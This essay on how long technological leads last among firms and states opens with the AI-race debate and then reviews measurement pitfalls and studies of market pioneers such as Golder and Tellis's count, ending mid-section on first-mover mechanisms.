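# How long technological leads last among firms and states

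## What is a technological lead, and what would its base rate be?

A firm or state has a technological lead when it has a working capability that no rival has, or a better version of it than any rival. The lead ends when a rival invents the same thing independently, copies it, buys it, steals it or replaces it with something better. Management scholars have studied for decades how companies gain and lose leads, and political scientists have asked similar questions about weapons. More recently, the subject has entered a debate about artificial intelligence in which both sides appeal to history.

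Some people think a small lead in AI could settle who holds power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could give just as lopsided an advantage, because such systems would do decades of weapons research in a few years. If progress were fast enough, a lead of "mere months" might do.

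Others think technological leads are soon lost. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that even before the digital era, new weapons spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them, and they expect AI to spread faster still. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind.

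Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organization RAND, describes much the same split and complains that the debate often relies on competing intuitions. That seems right, and part of the trouble is that the two historical cases are evidence about different questions, so both sides could be right about their own example. The Gulf War shows what a very large gap does on a battlefield. It gives little evidence about how long such gaps last, and the step from a gap of 20 years to a gap of two depends entirely on the forecast that AI will speed up research. R1 is evidence about how quickly a rival can close a gap, but not about what OpenAI could have done with its four months if it had been trying to use them to gain power.

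### Four ways to time a lead

"How long did the lead last?" can mean at least four things. Suppose a company called Alder sells the first battery of a new kind. Two years later a rival, Birch, sells one that stores half as much energy. Alder keeps improving its battery, so Birch doesn't match it until year 7. In year 9 Birch brings out a better one. Alder still makes unusually high profits because carmakers signed long supply contracts with it early on, the last of which runs out in year 14.

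| What one measures | Alder's answer |
|---|---|
| Time until a second actor has the technology at all | 2 years |
| Time until a rival matches the leader's quality | 7 years |
| Time until the leader loses first place | 9 years |
| Time until the gain in profit or power is gone | 14 years |

All four answers are correct, so someone who wanted to show that leads are short, or long, could choose the answer that fits. The four kinds of lead don't always end in this order. A price war in year 3 would have wiped out Alder's extra profit while its battery was still the best on the market. Sometimes a company loses several kinds of lead at once. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their edge in both market share and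 profit once the third generation arrived.

The length of a lead is easy to confuse with the lag, which is the time between the leader reaching some level of capability and a given follower reaching the same level. If Birch's battery in year 4 is as good as Alder's was at launch, Birch's lag at that level is four years. If a follower always stays exactly six months behind, the lag is six months but the lead never ends. A lead described as "six months" may therefore have already lasted a decade.

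This ambiguity is common in the AI dispute. The four months between o1 and R1 are a lag, and so is the lead that the AI company Anthropic wants for the United States. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls on chips, and on the copying of American models, might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, which means holding the distance between two competitors steady. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that a leader will soon be overtaken, though it is good evidence that no single advance will stay exclusive for long.

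It is also hard to say when a lead begins. It could be dated from the first laboratory demonstration, the first sale or the first use in war, and these may be years apart. Marvin Lieberman, a professor of strategy at UCLA, notes in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* that the exact date on which a firm entered a market is often unclear, and that observers disagree about how broad the market is. Observers who define the market differently can therefore disagree about which firm was first.

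### What a lead brings

Having a technological lead is distinct from benefiting from it. Two terms describe the benefit, one for a modest advantage and one for an extreme advantage.

A first-mover advantage is a gain in share, profit, survival or power that comes from being first and not from being better. It is hard to measure because the two causes are hard to separate. Lieberman explains that a pioneer may succeed because of the skills that allowed it to be a pioneer, in which case it might have done equally well by entering second. The benefit should be measured in profit, but many studies use market share or survival because these are easier to observe. Lieberman and David Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), add that studies differ on whether they look at the short term or the long term. Sytsma's glossary instead defines a first-mover advantage as an early lead that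 lasts for a limited time, whether or not being first produced the benefit.

The most extreme kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A state could have such an advantage and never use it. Whether a technology is enough also depends on circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be nowhere near enough today.

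The phrase has since spread beyond philosophy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, US policy circles took up the idea that whoever first built artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance. The definition is hard to apply even with hindsight. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, opened by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage in its first year with the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. Participants also argued about the Spanish conquests in the Americas.

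How long a lead lasts does not determine whether it is decisive. A firm may lead for thirty years in a technology that gives it no power over anyone, while a state with a decisive advantage would need to keep it only long enough to act on it.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

When examples conflict, one way to proceed is to count cases. A base rate is how often something happens, or how long it lasts, across a class of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 40 out of 100 new weapons had reached a second country within five years, the base rate would be 40%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about the next new weapon would start from that figure.

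The difficulty is deciding which cases are "comparable". Any case belongs to many classes, and the base rate depends on which class we choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects everyone who uses probabilities.

Much of the dispute about AI is over which technologies to compare it with. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, and give as examples stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest computer chips. They set these aside because both depend on factories, enormous investment and know-how that engineers pick up only by doing the work, whereas advances in AI spread through published papers, public access to the models and the hiring of rivals' researchers. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important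 ingredient of AI, that China cannot make enough advanced chips without the same machines that Arbel and Tokson set aside, and that more computing power also yields better algorithms. Leads in AI should be short if it is classed with software, but could be long if it is classed with chips. Counting past leads cannot settle which class is right, but separate counts for the two classes would show how much the choice affects the base rate.

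The class should also include only leads in technologies that somebody else wants. For decades after 1969, the United States was the only country that had landed people on the Moon, partly because no other country thought it was worth the cost. Those decades therefore don't show how long a determined rival would have needed to do the same.

### Missing failures and unfinished leads

Even with a well-chosen class, a count can be wrong because of which cases it includes. The most familiar error is survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the cases that lasted. Lieberman explains that written sources and people's memories may reach back only as far as the first company that succeeded. The real pioneers, which failed before anyone recorded them, are then left out, and a follower is counted as the pioneer. For example, Procter & Gamble's Pampers was not the first disposable diaper, according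 to the UCLA Anderson Review. The bias can be large. When Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis went back to historical sources in 1993, they found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed.

A less familiar problem is how to count leads that are still running. Suppose three of five leads ended after 2, 3 and 5 years, and the other two have lasted 6 and 8 years so far. Statisticians call the unfinished leads censored, because we know only their minimum length. Dropping them because they have no final figure leaves a median of 3 years, but it excludes the two longest leads because they are long.

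Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains for cancer research. Applied to leads, it estimates *S*(*t*), the probability that a lead lasts longer than *t* years. At each *t* when at least one lead ends, we multiply the previous estimate by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of leads known to be running just before *t* and *d* is the number that end at *t*. An unfinished lead counts in *n* for as long as we know it was running, and is then dropped without being counted as an ending.

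| Year | Running just before (*n*) | Ending (*d*) | Fraction that continue | Estimated *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |

The median is 5 years, when the estimate first falls to one half or below. After that, the estimate stays at 0.40 because no further lead has ended, so the data are not enough to calculate a mean.

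Treating the two unfinished leads as if they ended today would also give a median of 5 in this example, but only by luck. If we added a sixth lead that began a year ago and is still running, this method would count it as a one-year lead, and the median would fall to 4. The Kaplan–Meier median would stay at 5, because a lead that is one year old gives no information about what happens in years 2, 3 and 5.

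Clark and colleagues stress that the method requires censoring to be uninformative, meaning that the cases that drop out of view should have the same prospects as those that remain. Technological leads may well violate this condition. Leads that are unfinished only because the researcher stopped collecting data generally meet it, but a lead may not if it dropped out of view because the pioneer, about to be overtaken by a rival, sold itself to a larger company. Treating that lead as merely unfinished would make leads look more durable than they are. Also, with only five cases, one more early ending would move the median noticeably.

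### Why a snapshot shows mostly long leads

The last mistake is to estimate how long leads last from those that exist today, because long leads are overrepresented among them. Suppose that each year one lead begins that will last 2 years and another begins that will last 10, so the true mean is 6 years. At any given moment, 2 short leads and 10 long ones are running. Long leads are therefore half of all leads that begin but 83% of those running at that moment. The mean full length of those 12 leads would be (2 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 12, or about 8.7 years.

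This is length bias. The chance that a lead shows up in a snapshot is proportional to how long it lasts. Epidemiologists meet the same thing when they survey people who are currently ill or currently in some line of work, and *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* gives the general formula:

mean length in the snapshot = true mean × (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example the standard deviation is 4 and the mean is 6, so CV² is 16/36, or about 0.44, and 6 × (1 + 0.44) is again about 8.7. If all leads were equally long, CV would be zero and the snapshot would be accurate, but its error grows as their lengths vary more.

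The calculation assumes that leads begin at an even rate, which *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* calls the stationarity assumption. This assumption is doubtful in a fast-growing field. If the number of new leads doubled every year, recent leads would make up a larger share of those under way at any given time, and the share of long leads would be about 57%.

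In practice a snapshot usually shows only how old each lead is now. In the steady case, the average age would be about 4.3 years, because on average a snapshot catches leads halfway through. Waiting for every lead on the list to end would give an average of 8.7 years, while the true figure is 6. The stealth and chip-printing leads that Arbel and Tokson mention are the sort of case a snapshot turns up. They show that leads can last several decades, but not how often they do. Estimating that requires listing leads by when they began, including those that ended almost at once, and following each one forward, with any still running entered as censored.

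## How often do firms that open a new market stay ahead?

Companies are a good place to start counting leads because there are many of them and the business press has covered them for more than a century. The best-known count is Golder and Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and tried to identify the first firm to sell each kind of product, which they call the market pioneer. Nearly half of the pioneers had failed, and only 11% still led their market. Most earlier published research had suggested that pioneers tended to stay ahead.

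### The case for pioneers before 1993

Much of that research used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of survey answers from businesses. Pioneers in PIMS held about 30% of their markets on average, compared with 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants, according to Tellis and Golder's 1996 article *First to Market, First to Fail?* in MIT Sloan Management Review. About 70% of market leaders in the database were pioneers.

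Glen Urban and colleagues found similar results in 1986 using a separate database called ASSESSOR. They estimated that the second brand to enter a market would win 71% as much share as the pioneer, and the third 58% as much. In a market with three brands, the pioneer's share would be 1 / (1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44%. They knew of no pioneer in their data that had failed.

In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* looked up the brands that had led 25 product categories in 1923, among them Kodak cameras, Gillette razors and Campbell's soup. Nineteen were still first, and the other six were still in the top five.

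Golder and Tellis found three faults in the databases. Both had survivorship bias, since they covered only businesses that still existed. Both also relied on one person in each firm to report when the firm had entered, or whether it had been early. That person may not know the market's early history, and people at a dominant firm may like to think it was first. Finally, businesses in the PIMS survey could call themselves "one of the pioneers", so a single market could have several. About 52% of the businesses chose that description.

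Researchers can misidentify the first product in a market. Urban's team, for example, listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Golder and Tellis found that Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years earlier. Miller has made the same mistake in its advertisements, as Golder notes in Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*.

PIMS also over-represents successful businesses. Abel (1995), in *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, notes that 76% of the businesses in it ranked among the top three in their markets. The published figures are consistent with this. If 52% of businesses were pioneers and nearly half of those led their markets, about a quarter of all businesses in the database were pioneers in first place. Pioneers made up 70% of leaders, so roughly a third of all the businesses were leaders. An average from such a group is a poor guide to what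 a new pioneer should expect.

The *Advertising Age* list has a different problem. Most of its brands were later entrants that had already overtaken the pioneer by 1923. Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 12 of the 25 categories, and only one of those pioneers, Crisco shortening, was the brand on the list. Kellogg started selling cereal 43 years after a brand called Granula, and Kodak entered 49 years after the first daguerreotype cameras. Going by the dates in their table, the listed brands in those 12 categories entered an average of 25 years after the pioneer.

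### Finding out who was really first

To avoid these faults, Golder and Tellis worked from records written while each market was still new. They distinguish the market pioneer from the inventor, who develops the important technology, and from the product pioneer, who makes the first working model. In mainframe computers, for example, the product pioneer was the University of Pennsylvania, which built ENIAC, and the market pioneer was Remington Rand, which sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

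Raytheon had a working microwave oven in 1946, but the first sale in the table was Amana's, 20 years later in 1966.

For each category they looked for 17 facts, including who entered when, who led during the early growth of the market, who led at the time of the study and how large each one's share was. They took usable information from 450 articles in 25 periodicals and from 125 books. Each source had to pass four tests:

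- The writer was in a position to know the facts.
- The writer had no stake in them.
- The publication had a long-standing reputation for accuracy.
- Another source agreed.

Sources from the time can help identify a market's pioneers. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". A reader today would guess that these phrases described McDonald's, and a survey of surviving restaurant chains would probably have missed Howard Johnson's role.

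They began with 17 fairly recent consumer products, such as video recorders, dishwashers and diet cola. The results surprised them, so they added two groups in which pioneers should have done better: the 12 categories from the *Advertising Age* list, and seven categories with a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox in copying machines and Polaroid in instant photography. All the percentages come from these 36 categories. A further 14 categories, mostly from the same magazine list, were too old for anyone to say who came first (soap and tea had been on sale for centuries). For these, they recorded only the long-lived leader and some early sellers.

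### What became of the pioneers

| Group | Categories | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' mean market share | Pioneers still leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Recent consumer products | 17 | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| From the *Advertising Age* list | 12 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Famous pioneers | 7 | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| Durable goods | 18 | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| Nondurable goods | 18 | 28% | 13% | 11% |

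The 19 pioneers that survived had a mean market share of 19% in 1990. Counting failed pioneers as having a share of zero lowers the mean across all 36 categories to 10%, compared with 30% in PIMS. Leaving out the failures would account for 9 of the 20 percentage points between the two figures. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to firms that PIMS and ASSESSOR had wrongly classed as pioneers, but they could not check this fully because both databases were private.

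Pioneers failed more often in durable goods such as appliances and cameras (12 of 18) than in nondurable goods such as food and detergent (5 of 18). Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durable goods. The difference is probably real, since a gap this large would occur only about 4% of the time if both groups had the same underlying failure rate (Fisher's exact test). But the same number of pioneers, two of 18, still held first place in each group. Slower technological change seems to have helped pioneers stay in business but not keep the lead.

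Four pioneers still led: Crisco, Coca-Cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in color television. Golder and Tellis regard Crisco as the only clear case of a lead that came from being first, though it had slipped to second in the 1983 magazine list they reprint. Coca-Cola started as one of thousands of patent medicines and contained cocaine, which may explain some of the repeat purchases. Bell secured the telephone market only after a patent settlement that gave Western Union 20% of its revenues for 17 years. The RCA brand was still first, but General Electric had sold the business to a French company because it wasn't profitable enough.

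Golder and Tellis had enough information to measure how long pioneers led in the 16 categories that began after the Second World War. A pioneer leads by default when it makes its first sale, and these pioneers kept first place for 12 years on average. A few long leads pulled the average up, and the median was only five years, which was also the most common figure. RCA had led in color television since 1954 and hadn't yet lost its place, so the full length of its lead is unknown. This makes the average slightly too low but doesn't affect the median, since RCA had already led for far more than five years.

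### How precise the figures are

Thirty-six is a small number of cases. A standard way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. If a share *p* of *n* cases had some outcome, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For the 17 failures in 36 categories, this comes to (0.526 ± 0.172) / 1.107, or about 32% to 63%. For the four pioneers that still led, it is (0.164 ± 0.116) / 1.107, or about 4% to 25%. So the data fit a world where a third of pioneers fail as well as one where three-fifths do. They don't fit the PIMS figure, according to which almost half of pioneers lead their markets.

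These intervals assume that the 36 categories are a random sample of all new markets, but Golder and Tellis chose them by judgement. They argue that their choices favored pioneers. Two of the three groups came from lists of famous or long-lasting brands. Every category had also succeeded, so the sample leaves out pioneers whose product nobody wanted. If they missed an even earlier seller, it had probably failed, because a survivor would have advertised being first. Marvin Lieberman still considers the problem of counting failed pioneers unsolved, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

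All this suggests that the true failure rate is higher than 47%, but Golder and Tellis also define product categories broadly, which raises their figure by turning up more forgotten early entrants. They count a French camera of 1864, the Dubroni, as the pioneer of instant photography, 83 years before Polaroid. They also count 3M, not Xerox, as the pioneer of office copying, which other researchers dispute. A narrower definition would make Polaroid a pioneer that led for decades. Golder and Tellis argue that with narrow enough categories every leader becomes the pioneer of something, so no evidence could count against the advantage of being first. That's a fair point, but it doesn't tell us how broad a category should be.

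Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure if sales in the category under its original brand name ended. A firm that sold its brand to a competitor at a good price, or left the market after several profitable years, could therefore count as a failure. They had data on market share but not on profit, and they point out that every pioneer has the market to itself for a while and may earn well from it. They also did not account for price, advertising or product quality, so their count shows how often pioneers lost but not why.

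Market share is also an imperfect guide to technological leads, because a firm can lose first place in sales while its product is still the best available, or hold first place with an inferior product. The five-year median most closely measures the time until the leader loses first place in sales.

### The firms that overtook them

Golder and Tellis suspected that many of the "pioneers" in the older databases were really early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when a market began to grow quickly. Early leaders had a mean share of 28%, almost the same as the figure for pioneers in PIMS, one of those databases. Only 8% of early leaders had failed, and 53% still led. Early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the postwar categories. The firms that led at the time of the study had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneer, or 11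 in the postwar categories.

Golder and Tellis conclude from this that a firm might do well to let others explore a market and then enter with large resources. The evidence doesn't fully support this advice, because an early leader is by definition a firm that has already outsold its early rivals. The 53% figure for early leaders is therefore not the chance that a typical later entrant had. Other firms entered at about the same time as each early leader and lost. When Xerox launched its office copier in 1959, *Business Week* counted about 30 manufacturers of copying machines, most of them already selling to offices.

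A fairer comparison would set the pioneer against a follower picked at random. Golder and Tellis don't make this comparison, but their totals allow a rough version. They cover about 500 brands in 50 categories, or 10 per category. Only one brand in each category can lead, so a brand picked at random would have about a 10% chance of leading, compared with 11% for pioneers. If the records missed many small, short-lived followers, as seems likely, the true figure for followers is lower and pioneers did somewhat better than average. The study is therefore strong evidence that pioneers seldom keep first place, but much weaker evidence that they would have done better to wait.

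In a later article, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1996, the two attributed lasting leadership to five causes: a vision of the mass market, persistence, willingness to commit money, constant innovation, and the use of assets from an existing business. They then extended their historical study to 66 markets for a book. As they report in an article for MarketingProfs, they again found that pioneers mostly fail, have small market shares and rarely stay in front.

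Their cases include Sony, which worked for more than 20 years on a video recorder for the mass market while Ampex, the leader in both technology and sales, kept to a niche. Another is Haloid, the small firm that became Xerox, which spent 14 years and much of its money on its copier. But looking for traits that winners share invites the survivorship bias that their own count was designed to avoid. Some firms presumably persisted for 14 years and then went bankrupt, and without knowing how many, it's hard to say how much persistence helps. One of their examples of lasting leadership was AOL, which lost its lead within a few years as customers moved to broadband.

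### A second count

Abel, in a doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, made a similar count of 52 products, half of them industrial. Pioneers did worse than in the earlier count. Only four of the 52 first entrants (7.7%) still led, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 18%, and first entrants' mean market share was 4.3%. Those leaders were Sony in CD players, Bausch & Lomb in soft contact lenses, and Intel in both microprocessors and flash memory. Consumer and industrial products had the same success rate, which is some evidence that the earlier result wasn't limited to groceries and appliances.

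Part of the difference arises because Abel tracked firms, while Golder and Tellis tracked brands. Abel found that 27% of first entrants survived as independent sellers, but estimated that counting brands would raise this to about half, close to Golder and Tellis's 53%. The definition also affects how many pioneers count as leaders. In sports drinks, superpremium ice cream and the sweetener aspartame, the pioneering product apparently still led but had a new owner. Including those three would bring the number of pioneers still leading to seven of 52, or 13%.

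The 11 products that appear on both lists provide a check on how reliably historians can identify a pioneer. The lists name different firms for five of them: personal computers, wine coolers, light beer, fax machines and video games. In four of the five, Abel found an earlier seller. For personal computers, for instance, the earlier study names MITS in 1975, and Abel names Scelbi in 1974. None of the firms named for these five products still led its market, so the disagreement doesn't change the number of pioneers in first place.

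Doubtful entry dates also affect how long leads appear to last. Both studies date the market entry of Johnson & Johnson's Chux, the first disposable diaper, to 1950, but the notes to the 1996 article in MIT Sloan Management Review cite a 1935 magazine item about Chux "throw-away diapers."

Subject to that caution, Abel found that first entrants led for 6.6 years on average, or 5.3 years if Monsanto's 73-year lead in saccharin is excluded. In 17 of the 52 products, the first entrant led for a year or less. Advanced Memory Systems, which sold the first dynamic memory chip in 1970, was ahead for about four months before Intel took over half the market.

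Many of the longer leads were in markets that were still small. Abel found that a new product took about eight and a half years on average to gain acceptance, and that about 70% of first entrants had lost first place by the time sales were growing quickly. Johnson & Johnson led in disposable diapers for 15 years, during which annual sales reached only $10 million. Between 1966 and 1970, annual sales rose to $130 million, and Procter & Gamble took 92% of the market.

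Abel found that 97% of the firms among the top three in their markets were followers, but here too it matters how many followers there were. Followers came to lead the personal computer market, but only a few of the hundreds that entered succeeded. According to Abel, Apple entered after more than 50 other makers, IBM and Compaq were each around the 150th to enter, and Gateway and Packard Bell were around the 400th. Nearly all the firms that entered before IBM had left the business by the early 1990s.

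### How long established leaders last

Once a firm has come through this early period, its position is much safer, though less so than the *Advertising Age* list suggested. In 2000, Golder went back to the source of that list and found that it covered 100 categories, of which the magazine had reported on 25, mostly foods. Across all 100 categories, only 23% of the leaders of 1923 were still first in 1997, compared with the magazine's figure of 76%, though nearly half were in the top five (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016, *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences*).

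*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) recorded the leader in 125 product categories at up to seven dates between 1921 and 2010. According to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, nearly 50 of the categories were technology products, and the researchers excluded products that had almost disappeared, such as typewriters. Excluding these products probably makes leaders look more durable, since a firm that leads a dying market is in trouble even if nobody overtakes it.

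Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports 500 comparisons between the leading brand at one date and the leader at the next. The same brand led both times in 330 of them (66%), a new brand had taken over in about 30%, and an earlier leader had come back in 18 (4%). The 66% is hard to interpret by itself because the dates are unevenly spaced. The first gap runs from 1921 to 1962 and the last from 2005 to 2010, and keeping first place for 41 years is much harder than keeping it for five.

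In an earlier version of the study, more than 95% of leading brands kept first place from one year to the next, according to Tuck School of Business' *Don't Cry for Coca-Cola*. If a fraction *r* of leaders keeps first place each year, *r*ᵗ keep it for *t* years, and half have lost it after ln 0.5 / ln *r* years. At exactly 95% that is 13.5 years, and at 96.6% it is 20. Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that the time for half the leaders to fall varied from 12 to 52 years depending on the era and type of product. Those times correspond to yearly losses of about 5.6% and 1.3%.

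These figures are much longer than the five-year median for pioneers because the studies start measuring at different points. Golder and Tellis timed pioneers from their first sale, when the market barely existed. Golder, Irwin and Mitra started with whichever brand was in first place on a given date. A brand that leads for a long time is more likely to be in first place then, so their sample includes more long leads. The five-year median applies better to a firm that has just launched something new, and the longer figures to a firm that already leads an established market.

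Leads can be even more persistent within regions than in national figures. Bronnenberg and Dubé describe a study that compared the top two brands in 27 kinds of packaged goods, region by region, in 1948–1968 and again in 2006–2008. On average, a brand's share in a region was about the same in both periods. The study covered only brands that had survived, in categories such as food and household goods, where technology changes slowly. Golder, Irwin and Mitra likewise found that leaders lasted longer than average in food and household supplies, and less time than average in clothing and durable goods.

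They also found that a brand that loses first place seldom gets it back. They examined this more closely using quarterly sales in 883 categories from 2003 to 2008. Brands regained the lead 1,004 times within three quarters of losing it, but only 219 times in the next 13 quarters and four times in the two after that, according to strategy+business. Some of this decline occurs because the data cover only 23 quarters, so a brand could be seen returning after 17 quarters only if it had lost the lead within the first six. But the drop after three quarters is too steep for this to explain all of it. The many quick returns suggest that brands often lose first place briefly just because a rival has a good quarter.

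Leads have become shorter over time. Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that leaders kept their place substantially less often in recent decades than earlier in the century. There was already a hint of this in 1993, when 60% of early leaders in prewar categories still led, compared with 44% in postwar ones, even though rivals had had decades longer to overtake the prewar leaders. According to the Tuck School of Business, Golder now tells companies to expect 11 to 16 years in first place in mature markets, and less for technology products.

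## Why do other studies find an advantage in being first?

A 47% failure rate for pioneers means little without knowing how often later entrants failed. *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?* (Robinson and Min, 2002) compares the two groups in industrial goods and finds that 66% of pioneers were still in the market ten years after entering, compared with 48% of early followers.

### Followers fail too

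Robinson and Min used the *Thomas Register*, a national buying guide that lists American manufacturers by product. By comparing old and new editions, they found 167 product categories that began between the 1960s and the 1980s with a single first entrant. They defined early followers as the 267 firms that entered in the first year the pioneer had a rival, typically three years after the pioneer started.

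| | Pioneers | Early followers |
|---|---|---|
| Survived five years | 87% | 70% |
| Survived ten years | 66% | 48% |

These figures are compatible with Golder and Tellis's 47% failure rate, which counts failures over a pioneer's whole life. In Robinson and Min's sample, 13% of pioneers failed in the first five years and 24% of the survivors failed in the next five. If they kept failing at that second rate, 47% would be gone after about 14 years, and nearly all of Golder and Tellis's pioneers had entered longer ago than that. By the same calculation, about 65% of the early followers would be gone by then, so a 47% failure rate could be fairly good.

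The studies conflict mainly over the advice to let someone else go first. Robinson and Min found that a short wait helped somewhat, since early followers were most likely to survive if they entered about two years after the pioneer. Waiting longer hurt them and helped the pioneer.

Part of the pioneers' advantage came from having no competition for a while. When Robinson and Min measured survival for both pioneers and their rivals from the year the first rival arrived, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 11 at five years, and from 18 to 7 at ten. The 7-point gap could easily be due to chance in a sample this size, although it became statistically significant once they adjusted for firm size, industry growth and other differences.

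The sample also favors pioneers. Robinson and Min compared editions ten or twenty years apart, so they missed markets that appeared and quickly vanished. They also required every market to have at least one follower, which excluded any firm that launched a product nobody wanted, attracted no rivals and closed. Followers face less of this risk, because someone else has already tested whether the product sells.

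Another limitation is that many of these markets weren't very new. The 1999 register had about 63,700 product categories, including 128 kinds of lights. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University dissertation that Robinson supervised, separated incremental products from "really new" ones. Pioneers outlived early followers in the incremental markets, but 55 pioneers in the really new markets showed no significant advantage over 101 early followers. A sample of 55 could be too small to reveal a modest difference, but the really new markets are the ones that most resemble the market for a new technology.

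Results from single industries are mixed too. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) reports that pioneers survived at least as long as later entrants in pharmaceuticals and packaged goods. Order of entry made no difference to survival in chemicals or among small-town Iowa newspapers. In medical imaging, firms that entered later survived longer.

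### What a longer head start is worth

Among brands that survive, being early does seem to bring a larger share of the market. Urban's team estimated that a brand's share relative to the pioneer's was roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is its place in the order of entry. The fourth brand could expect about half the pioneer's share if it matched the pioneer in advertising and in how well its product suited buyers. The formula doesn't include the time between entries, so it gives the second brand the same relative share whether it arrived six months or ten years after the pioneer.

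In *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, Huff and Robinson (1994) found that across 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, a longer head start gave the pioneer a larger advantage in market share, which then shrank over years of competition. After more than two decades, the second brand had caught up, but the third and later brands still trailed.

The two-decade figure comes from comparing markets of different ages, not from following the same markets over time. Robinson and colleagues explain that the share data date from about 1983. In markets that began before 1957, the second brand's share had caught up with the pioneer's, but in those that began between 1960 and 1974, it was still about 20% lower. Some of the apparent catching up may be survivorship bias, because weak second brands in the older markets had had more time to disappear.

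Brown and Lattin (1994), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage*, likewise argue that a brand gains from the time it has spent on sale as well as from its place in the order. Robinson and colleagues give an example from their model, in which a second brand enters 5 years after the pioneer and a third enters 20 years after it:

| | Pioneer | Second brand | Third brand |
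|---|---|---|---|
| Share when the market is 25 years old | 41% | 36% | 24% |
| Share in the very long run | 36% | 33% | 31% |

The pioneer never quite loses its advantage in this model. But the model describes brands that survive, in markets where nothing makes the pioneer's product obsolete.

### Why leads last

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard list of mechanisms in their 1988 article *First-Mover Advantages* and later added network effects. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they advise being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism.

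One mechanism is the learning curve. A firm's costs per unit fall as it gains experience, so the firm that started first can keep its costs below its rivals' if it keeps what it learns to itself, which is often difficult. Lieberman studied 39 chemical industries with steep learning curves and found that knowledge of the processes still spread enough for later firms to enter. Robinson and colleagues reported that surviving pioneers in the PIMS database had total cost savings of only 1 to 2%.

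A pioneer can also take scarce assets before anyone else wants them, such as mineral deposits, good locations or supermarket shelf space. Quaker Oats launched its chewy granola bar in four flavors at once, which strained its factories but left fewer openings for rivals. In PIMS, pioneers' lead in product quality shrank sharply after 20 years, but their lead in the breadth of their product range mostly lasted.

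Switching costs keep customers from leaving. They include the cost of retraining staff or buying new software, and the risk of trying something unfamiliar. A 1988 study of American drugs found that original brands cost on average 127% more than generic versions, yet held about half of the market two years after their patents expired. Generics have competed more successfully since the law changed in 1984. For packaged goods, Urban's team estimated that a second brand would have to keep spending 3.4 times as much as the pioneer on advertising to catch up.

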